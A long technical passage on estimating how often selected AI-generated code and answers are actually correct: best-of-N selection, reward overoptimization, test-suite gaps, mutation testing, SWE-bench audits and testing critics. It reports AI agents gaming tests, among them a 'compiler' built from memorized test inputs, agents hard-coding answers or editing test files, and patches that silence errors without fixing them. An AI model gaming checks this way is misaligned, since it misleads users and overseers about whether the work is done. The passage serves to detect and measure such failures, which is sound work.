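Stopping at the first accepted candidate saves compute but doesn't raise precision, because that candidate is no more likely to be correct than a random one from all those accepted for the problem. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, early stopping matched the success of a fixed number of tries while using 5–25% less of the budget. Putting the unused budget toward unsolved problems raised success by about half a percentage point. Those problems are harder, though, so the added answers probably deserve less confidence than the rest.

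### Choosing the highest score

When a system delivers the top-scoring candidate, the number of candidates it draws can change precision even on a single problem. With more draws, the delivered candidate more often comes from the very top of the score range. Precision then depends on the fraction of candidates at those scores that are correct, which may differ from the fraction correct among all candidates above a threshold.

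Suppose a critic's scores divide the 1,000 candidates from the first section into three bands. The verifier in that section accepted the 300 candidates in the middle and high bands, and 180 of them were correct.

| Critic's score | Candidates | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 20 | 3% |
| Middle | 280 | 176 | 63% |
| High | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The high band consists mostly of polished but wrong patches that the critic scores too highly. If every request produces candidates in these proportions, the top-scoring candidate is correct 20% of the time with one try and 53% with ten, because with more candidates the system can usually avoid the low band. With 100 candidates, the top scorer is correct only 26% of the time, because at least one polished wrong patch is nearly always present. Delivering any candidate from the middle or high band would keep precision at 60% for any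 N.

Iyengar proves that, in general, as N grows, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the share of correct candidates in the highest score band that any candidate reaches. In practice, this share can be high or low. The Weaver scores in the first section did better than accept-or-reject judges on MATH-500 but worse on GPQA. On SWE-bench Verified, with at least two attempts, taking the agent's top-scoring patch did better than every acceptance threshold Iyengar tried.

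The top of the score range is also hard to measure because few candidates score that high. When Iyengar replaced the observed extremes of the score distribution with those of a normal curve, a forecast that had been 5 points too high became 7 points too low. A developer who plans to draw 100 candidates therefore needs to check the accuracy of actual winners from batches of 100. The same applies to tournaments, where a comparator's verdicts decide the winner.

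Even a scorer that is right on average will overrate the candidates it ranks highest, because a candidate can get a high score by being good or by being lucky, and the top-scoring candidate is usually both. Economists and decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006).

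Suppose that score = quality + noise, where quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. For a candidate with score x,

expected quality = mean + (x − mean) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Since the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. The best of ten candidates scores about 2.2 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its expected quality is only about 1.1 above. The figures are about 3.5 and 1.8 for the best of 100 and about 4.6 and 2.3 for the best of 1,000, so the overstatement grows with the number of candidates.

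A developer who knows both variances can apply this correction to the winning score without adjusting further for N. In practice, the variances differ between problems and the noise may not be normal, so it's safer to compare winning scores with the reference standard.

Requiring the score to clear a threshold can make the bias worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help. Suppose a change lowers performance by e, and the measurement error has mean zero and standard deviation e. The system accepts the change only if its measured effect is above zero. Among accepted changes, the error averages about 1.53e, so a harmful change appears to improve performance by about 0.53e.

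### Reward overoptimization

In the model with normal noise, the winner's true quality still rises with N, but more slowly than its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that with real reward models, true quality can eventually fall as N grows, which they called overoptimization.

Human ratings of so many answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to select among answers from GPT-3-type models, and scored the winners with the gold model. As n, the number of candidates, increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

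gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the delivered answers away from the generator's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000. A developer who tests only small batches may never reach the decline, because d grows slowly, from about 1.2 at ten candidates to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000.

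Gao and colleagues got better gold scores with larger reward models and more training data, but found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d. For best-of-N, K grows like log N, so beyond some point more candidates don't help unless the developer also collects more comparisons. The rule closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

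Overoptimization also appears when the outcome is either right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small reward model to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On harder and more varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

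Their remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. To identify these, they trained a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. A poor prediction means the answer is unlike those in the training set. At N = 512, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K to 81.1%. On the BigBench-Hard tasks it gave 11.0%, while choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1%.

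Yu and colleagues worked with a small generator and a few small reward models, so the drop may be smaller or come later in other systems. A developer can check for the drop by running the system on problems with known answers and plotting the accuracy of the delivered answers against N, up to the largest N the system will use.

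## Find what a test suite leaves unchecked

The calculations in the last section need a value for f, the false accept rate. For a test suite, f depends on which inputs the tests cover, how closely they check the results, and whether the code's author could see the tests. A suite can catch nearly all mistakes of one kind and accept every mistake of another, so it helps to find out which kinds it accepts before estimating f.

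### How wrong code passes

The simplest gap in a test suite is an input that no test covers. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a SWE-bench issue in the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The official test used data with missing values in both. One model's patch removed them from each list separately and passed. When only x had missing values, the two lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

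A test can also try the right input but check too little of the result. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied patches for security flaws. Benchmarks often check these patches only by rerunning the input that crashed the program. In mruby, a version of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments wrongly, and another component crashed when it read them. An agent added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the crash but didn't fix the compiler, so some programs would now run on the wrong data without any error.

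The top three agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments passed the original crash test on more than 97% of tasks. Their pass rates fell to 75–82% when the tests included more crashing inputs, and to roughly half when the tests also compared the program's normal behaviour with that of a correctly patched copy. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash, so the drop is probably smaller for ordinary bugs.

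Sometimes a test's expected output is wrong. Suppose a shop's program charges £5 for delivery on orders that should ship free, and a model writes tests by reading that program. If it records £5 as the expected charge, the suite passes the faulty program and fails a corrected one. The risk is greatest when one agent writes both the code and the tests. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores new features using code and tests written by the same agent, acknowledges that a pass shows only that the code and tests agree and that existing behaviour is preserved in the tested cases.

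An agent that can read the tests can write code that handles those cases and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that use several features together. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Few failures were so blatant, but Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests while scoring roughly 43–48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The worst gaps also grew with the size of the program. *SpecBench* calls the whole gap "reward hacking", though it must include honest failures to make features work together, which also mislead anyone relying on the visible tests.

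The software that reads the test results can also be wrong. SWE-bench's program for extracting results from a text log misread some entries. UTBoost repaired the program and found 64 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes.

### Test coverage and fault detection

Developers often judge a suite by its test coverage. *Line coverage* is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. *Branch coverage* is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur during the tests; an "if" condition, for example, has two outcomes, true and false. Neither measure shows whether the tests checked the results.

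The function below calculates a delivery charge in pounds. Orders of £50 or more ship free, and so does every order from a member.

```
def delivery_charge(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose the suite has two tests, both for non-members. One checks that an £80 order costs nothing to deliver, and the other that a £20 order costs £5. Together they run every line and make the condition both true and false, so line and branch coverage are 100%. If the programmer had forgotten the rule for members, the tests would still pass with 100% coverage. Coverage measures how much of the existing code runs, so it can't reveal that a rule is missing.

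Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test runs a line, a fault confined to that line can't affect any test result, so the suite is equally likely to accept a program with or without the fault.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined how well coverage predicts fault detection. They measured 31,000 suites for five Java systems, according to *Silent Success* (2026), and judged them by whether they caught artificially planted faults. They concluded, as quoted in a review of the same title by Never Work in Theory (2021), that coverage had a moderate to high correlation with fault detection, but that this typically dropped to low or moderate when they controlled for suite size. Larger suites tend both to cover more code and to catch more faults.

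Other studies found stronger links between coverage and fault detection. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one large system and a strong one in another. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers usually have one suite to judge, not several to compare. It reports that, across many open-source projects, line coverage predicted the detection of planted faults better than other coverage measures did. But *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) found that coverage accounted for only about 3% of the variation in defects in actual files. Several files with 100% coverage had multiple defects.

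Coverage is a poor guide to whether a particular test suite written by a language model is good, though it may help a developer choose a model to write tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation between coverage and the share of bugs caught was typically below 0.2. Across models, tests from those with higher coverage also tended to catch more planted faults.

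Even for comparing models, coverage was a reliable indicator only when the models were shown correct code. A selection-based system that writes tests by reading its own candidates can't rely on coverage, because those candidates might contain the bug that the tests are supposed to find.

Coverage also does little to distinguish test suites when most of them score high. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites had close to 100% line coverage but varied widely in how many planted faults they caught, and the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only 0.11.

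A developer can instead measure how much of the *request* the tests exercise. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) found that, on HumanEval+ tasks with suites of three tests, covering all of the request rather than none raised the chance of catching a wrong program by 39 or 15 percentage points, depending on which model the researchers used to measure coverage. The benefit was smaller for larger suites. In the delivery example, this check would show that no test mentions members.

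### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose n tests use inputs picked at random from those that a program will meet in use. If the program fails on a share q of such inputs, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n passes:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a program passes 50 randomly drawn tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 5.8%. After 300 passes, the limit is about 1%. Fifty passes therefore can't rule out a program that fails on one input in twenty. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 95% chance of passing all 50 tests.

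The formula works only if the tests are representative, and hand-written tests rarely are. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a patch to Django, a web framework, that had to handle database passwords stored as text or as numbers. The official test used only a text password, and 25 patches that mishandled numeric passwords passed it. Fifty more tests with text passwords would have made the calculated limit much lower without catching any of those patches.

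The formula also assumes that someone chose the program before running the tests. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes 50 random tests with probability 0.95^50, or 7.7%. If a generator writes 100 such programs, about eight will pass, and a system that selects a passing program will deliver one of them. With ten such programs, the chance that at least one passes is 55%.

Selection can also make the 95% limit wrong far more than 5% of the time. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests, so if only one program is tested and it passes, it's reasonable to rule out a failure rate that high. But if a system tries 100 such programs, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes all 50 tests. The developer would then quote a limit of 5.8% for a program that fails 10% of the time.

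When the system tries N candidates, a safe correction is to divide the 5% by N:

q = 1 − (0.05/N)^(1/n)

With 100 candidates and 50 tests, the limit rises from 5.8% to 14%. Getting it back to 5.8% would take 127 tests. This correction is still valid only if nobody wrote or revised the candidates in response to the tests. An agent that reads a failed test and patches the code until it passes can fit all n tests without improving the code on other inputs.

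The easiest way around both problems is to run new random tests on the delivered program, using none that played a part in writing or choosing it. If it passes them all, the original formula applies, with n counting only the new tests. If it fails and the system picks another candidate, those tests have influenced the choice, so the developer needs new ones.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. The developer starts with a program that passes the suite and is believed to be correct, then makes copies, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault. The developer runs the suite on every mutant. If any test fails, the mutant is "killed"; otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original program, since no test could detect them.

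Applied to the delivery function and its two tests, with order totals in whole pounds, this gives the following results.

| Change to the function | Result |
|---|---|
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | Survives |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total >= 60` | Survives |
| `member or` removed | Survives |
| `or` becomes `and` | Killed by the £80 test |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Killed by the £80 test |
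| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Killed by the £20 test |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 49` | Left out, since behaviour is the same |

The suite kills three of six mutants, so its mutation score is 50% despite 100% coverage. Tests that checked only that the function runs without crashing would have had the same coverage and a score of zero.

The survivors show which tests to add. A test with a non-member's order of exactly £50 kills the first two, and one with a member's order of £20 kills the third, which raises the score to 100%. The suite could still miss faults other than these six.

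How well a mutation score predicts whether a test suite will catch real bugs depends on how closely the mutants resemble those bugs. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* describes a study by Chekam and colleagues in which mutation results tracked fault detection better than ordinary coverage did. But Zhao, Zhou and Cohen cite an earlier finding by Papadakis and colleagues that this link can mostly disappear when the suites are the same size. A language model's mistakes may also bear little resemblance to mutants such as a swapped operator.

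SWE-ABS addresses this by having a language model write the mutants. Given the correct patch for a SWE-bench issue, GPT-5 wrote variants that looked plausible and passed the existing tests. A majority vote of three language-model judgements then decided whether each variant was relevant to the issue and behaved differently from the correct patch. GPT-5 wrote new tests to reject the faulty variants that still passed. An initial round of added tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of 500 issues. Adding tests to cover lines that hadn't yet run raised this to 198, and adding the tests based on mutants raised it to 251.

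Faulty candidates from the system's own past work may be even better than invented mutants. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with failures that a suite should reject and keeping the tests that catch them.

Mutation testing can't show that the starting program is right. If the only program available is the candidate under review, a high score means that the tests are sensitive to changes in its behaviour, even where that behaviour is wrong. A previous release or a trusted solution is a better starting point.

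### Enlarged test suites

To estimate how many wrong programs a test suite has accepted, a developer can run more tests on the programs that passed. One way is to generate new inputs and compare each program's outputs with those of a trusted solution. A person then has to review the disagreements, because a program can differ from the trusted solution and still be acceptable. The share of passing programs found to be wrong is a minimum estimate of one minus the suite's precision, because the added tests will miss some faults too.

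Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem before language models could write useful patches. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it fixes the bug. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of the patches they examined from three early repair systems were incorrect. Most amounted to deleting part of the program's functionality.

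*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) measured how often programs that pass a benchmark's tests are wrong. For each benchmark, the DeepMind researchers took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. They judged 30% of the programs wrong on HumanEval, 60% on APPS, and 62% on the original CodeContests tests. The CodeContests share fell to 4% after they generated more tests and removed problems that still had too few.

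In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues used their tool EvalPlus to create HumanEval+, which has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. Measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Stroebl and colleagues later used HumanEval+ as their reference standard.

More recent work applies the same idea to SWE-bench. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original issue. Wang and colleagues also ran the other existing test files. UTBoost and SWE-ABS use language models to write new tests.

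| Added tests | Passing patches examined | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All existing project tests (Wang and colleagues) | Patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% |
| UTBoost, on 26 weakly tested issues in SWE-bench Verified | 584 | 15.7% |
| UTBoost, on 23 weakly tested issues in SWE-bench Lite | 599 | 28.4% |
| UTBoost, on all of SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, on all of SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |

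The last two rows cover the same patches, from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of them and SWE-ABS's tests rejected 2,184, so a low figure may only mean that the new tests were weak.

A high rejection rate can mean that the new tests were too strict. SWE-ABS checked for this by hand and found that, on 53 of the 500 issues, its tests required details of the official patch that a different correct patch might lack. The 19.8% rate was measured after those tests were revised. Excluding the 53 issues lowers it to 15.2%, or 1,683 rejected patches. With the revised tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

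Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

### Held-out tests

A held-out suite contains tests that the generator never sees. Before the system starts work, the developer writes the suite or sets aside part of an existing one, and stores it where the agent can't read or edit it. SpecBench's results suggest that these tests should combine features, since tests that repeat the visible ones with new numbers would miss features that fail only when used together. The system then runs the held-out tests on the delivered program. If it uses the results to revise the code or choose another candidate, the suite is no longer held out.

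An agent's own testing is weaker evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which tests run by the model Qwen3.6-27B had passed. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that would contain the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

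Held-out tests may add less when the only aim is to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily hard-code the test answers or edit the test files. A language model that read the code was highly effective at spotting the clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally. But held-out tests can also catch honest mistakes, which matter just as much to the user.

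### Reviewing programs that passed

Someone still has to read some of the programs, if only to decide whether a difference between two of them is a fault. Wang and colleagues made this easier by having a language model write tests that pass with the official patch and fail with the generated one, or the reverse. Their tool found such differences for 29.6% of the patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They then inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Combining this with the failures on existing tests, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, whereas counting every difference as an error would have given a figure almost three times as high.

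One patch they inspected was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, the library gave an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but the library would now accept coordinates that really were imaginary. A reviewer can catch this by asking whether the patch removes the cause of the problem or only the error message.

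The SWE-ABS researchers classified 100 of the patches that their new tests had rejected. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Small slips such as off-by-one errors were rare, so a reviewer's time is better spent checking that a patch handles the cases in the request than looking for such slips line by line.

A practical review starts with a random sample of programs that passed. The reviewer reads the request first and lists the behaviour it calls for, then looks for parts of that list that no test exercises. Special cases that match values in the tests, deleted features and edits to test files all deserve a closer look. For each fault, the reviewer writes a test that exposes it and runs that test on every program that passed for the same request, since several candidates may share the mistake. (Project maintainers also reject passing patches for reasons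 other than faulty behaviour, which the section on audits covers.)

### Test defects that reject correct code

OpenAI published two audits of SWE-bench benchmarks in 2026. Much of what they found was tests that reject correct code, which lowers t, the true accept rate, whereas the failures above raise f by admitting wrong code.

| Defect | Rejects correct code | Admits wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the request never mentions | Yes | No |
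| Tests check a feature that the request leaves out | Yes | No |
| Tests leave requested behaviour unchecked | No | Yes |
| The expected output is wrong | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious defects. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the request, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the request didn't describe.

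The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5–10% of the problems were invalid. Both reviews concentrated on problems that models failed, which helps find tests that reject correct code but is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong code.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% were broken. One category of problem was tests that checked too little of the requested feature. OpenAI's agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category. Human engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4%. Both groups reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed other tasks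 with weak tests.

Many of the broken tasks make a model's score too low, so "30% of tasks are broken" does not mean that 30% of passing patches are wrong. Tests that reject correct code don't let extra wrong code through, but they can still reduce precision in a selection-based system by removing correct candidates from the accepted pile. In the first section's table, lowering t from 90% to 45% while leaving f at 15% would reduce precision from 60% to 43%.

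OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the request for some SWE-bench Verified problems, which suggests that the models saw them in training. Shen and colleagues found that an average of 25% of agents' patches on a security benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes. A remembered fix may well be correct, so memorization raises the base rate of correct patches on public problems, and with it the precision of approvals. A company that uses the same agent and equally good tests on its private code should expect a larger share of its approved patches to be wrong than on the public problems.

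## Test a critic or comparator on the outputs it will judge

A developer has to test a critic or comparator by giving it outputs that experts have already graded and counting its mistakes. The developer can find the inputs a test suite leaves out by reading it, but a critic or comparator has nothing similar to read.

### Labelling the generator's own candidates

The most useful test of a critic uses recent candidates from the generator it will judge, written in response to the kinds of request that users send. Experts label each candidate correct or wrong without seeing the critic's verdict. They have to label rejected candidates too, because t and f depend on both the critic's rejections and its acceptances.

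The developer then calculates both rates separately for easy and hard requests, judging difficulty by how often the generator succeeds. The table splits the 1,000 candidates from the first section this way, again with invented numbers.

| Requests | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 of 160 (t = 94%) | 14 of 140 (f = 10%) | 91% |
| Hard | 30 of 40 (t = 75%) | 106 of 660 (f = 16%) | 22% |
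| All | 180 of 200 (t = 90%) | 120 of 800 (f = 15%) | 60% |

The overall precision of 60% doesn't match either group. Most of the difference between the groups comes from the base rate, which is 53% for easy requests and 6% for hard ones. The critic's error rates can also vary with difficulty. When Iyengar forecast how often a coding agent's selected patches would be right, allowing the critic's error rates to differ between issues cut the average forecast error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

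About 200 wrong candidates are enough to estimate an f of 15% to within five percentage points, and each difficulty group needs its own 200. Candidates for the same request often share a mistake, so it's better to take one or two from each of many requests than twenty from each of ten.

### Scores on public benchmarks

A critic's score on a public benchmark for judges can be misleading, although relying on it would save work. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) took a test set of 292 proofs with human grades and wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics. It marks a proof correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

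It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separated sections with rows of hyphens. A critic that relies on such cues would lose its advantage when choosing among one generator's proofs of the same problem, since they would all share a topic and style.

Mahdavi and colleagues therefore built a second test from problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. They trained a critic based on Qwen3-30B on human-graded proofs. On separate competition proofs, training raised its precision from 23% to 54%. On the balanced test, precision went only from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise, and the share of correct solutions that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. The researchers suspect that the critic had mostly learned to spot bad style, such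 as missing justifications. (The balanced test counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, so some of those rejections may have been fair.)

The wording of the critic's prompt mattered about as much as training. Before training, precision on the competition proofs ranged from 18% to 58% across three prompts. A developer should therefore test the critic with the exact prompt the system will use.

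Judge rankings don't carry over well between benchmarks either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks, and 11 of them moved four or more places in the ranking between benchmarks. Even if t and f stayed the same, precision would still change with the share of answers that are correct. A critic with t = 90% and f = 15% has a precision of 86% on a benchmark where half of the answers are correct, but 60% where one in five is correct.

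### Ranking accuracy within one problem

When a critic gives scores, developers often summarize its performance with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a critic scores ten candidates for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. It gives every easy-problem candidate 0.8 and every hard-problem candidate 0.3. Its AUC over all 20 candidates is 0.90, because most correct candidates belong to the easy problem and most wrong ones to the hard problem. But the scores within each problem are all equal, so choosing the top-scoring candidate is the same as picking at random.

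Such a critic has learned which problems are hard, which helps in deciding when to abstain but not in choosing among candidates for one request. To judge how well a critic chooses, the developer needs the AUC within each problem, averaged over the problems that have both correct and wrong candidates. For the critic that Iyengar studied on SWE-bench Verified, AUC was 0.79 over all patches and 0.75 within issues. The drop was modest even though the critic's average score for an issue correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it.

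### Planting known errors

A sample of real candidates may contain too few mistakes of a given kind to show whether the critic misses them. In that case, the developer can take correct outputs, insert one error of that kind into each, and compare how often the critic accepts the original and altered versions.

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three models as judges of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They used simple text edits to make four damaged copies of each solution, and each model judged both the originals and the copies. One of the models, R1-distill, has 8 billion parameters, and the other two are larger.

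| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer substituted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The fourth edit deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and kept the answer. It lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

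When the wrong number is in the middle of a solution, f is nearly equal to t, so approval from any of these critics is no evidence that the intermediate steps are right. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually flagged a wrong final answer, but they did so less often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value, even though more of the solution was then wrong. Their verdicts seem to depend mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agree, so they would often approve a solution that makes a mistake early and carries it through consistently.

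Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so a lenient judge might reasonably treat some of the edits as slips. They also tested no flagship models. They propose that whoever recommends a critic should publish the results of such a test on several hundred solutions.

Researchers who test AI reviewers of scientific papers have worked out much of how to design such a test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses twelve errors per paper, covering four types (mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues) at three levels of severity. It spreads them over three copies of the paper so that no copy looks unusually bad, and includes a clean copy to measure how often the reviewer objects to good work.

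Planted errors can easily be too obvious. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first 100 were so basic that the models found them immediately. Making harder ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Some planted errors also aren't errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40, of which 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two weren't errors. An expert should therefore check the planted errors before anyone counts how many the critic missed.

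Success on planted errors may overstate success on real ones, because a developer can plant only the kinds of mistake someone has thought of. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers it has low confidence in. They planted errors in correct answers to test whether each of the system's checks caught the kind of error it was built for. They also tested the overall confidence score on the system's real answers to 1,534 questions. On these, the score's AUC was only 0.62, and the system withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. They were most concerned about valid queries that answer a different question from the one asked, a real mistake that readers can easily miss.

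Planted errors are best for finding a critic's blind spots, while the generator's own mistakes are best for estimating f, the share of wrong outputs the critic accepts. A developer who has only planted errors needs to weight the results by how common each kind of error is among the generator's real mistakes. Suppose a critic accepts 5% of patches with a planted crash and 50% of patches that miss a case in the request. With equal numbers of each, f appears to be 27.5%. If four-fifths of the generator's real mistakes are missed cases, f is 41%. If 20% of all patches are correct (p) and the critic accepts 90% of those (t), the correction lowers estimated precision from 45% to 35%.

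### Critics of proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared two critics on 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid. A critic that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. In the two it missed, false claims about unfamiliar mathematics looked rigorous.

The second critic had to write out the justification for every step and either prove or cite each outside result. It rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones, so its t was 73%. One of those three relied on a certain kind of group being linear, which specialists take for granted but the critic did not accept without justification. Rejecting all ten invalid proofs is a good result, but the sample is small, so the 95% upper limit on f, by the formula for a run of passed tests, is still 26%.

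People still check important grades given by language models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena project had a jury of language models grade AI solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had people review every solution because such judges have known biases.

### Critics that check a list of requirements

A rubric is a list of specific requirements that a critic can check one at a time, which looks easier than judging overall quality. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such checks. Of these, 1,615 concerned long research reports and 843 concerned records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,400 tokens (word fragments). Two groups of people independently labelled every check, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

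The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of satisfied requirements that the critic accepts and the share of unsatisfied ones that it rejects. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on coding (GPT-5.4). Human annotators had similar scores when compared against the final labels, averaging 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding.

These are strong results, but balanced accuracy doesn't determine precision. A score of 90% could mean t = 100% and f = 20%, or t = 80% and f = 0%. If a fifth of the candidates are correct, precision is 56% in the first case and 100% in the second.

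Peng and colleagues read the critics' wrong verdicts and found two main failures. Sometimes a critic counted a partly met requirement as fully met, which raises f. At other times it demanded something the rubric didn't ask for, such as particular wording, which lowers t. In a condensed example from the paper, the rubric said that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant properly refused to paste a secret key but quoted the hidden rule to explain why. The critic wrongly passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret.

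Whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient depends on both the model and the task. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive, and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A developer who chose GPT-5.4 for its strictness with code would therefore get a more lenient verifier for reports.

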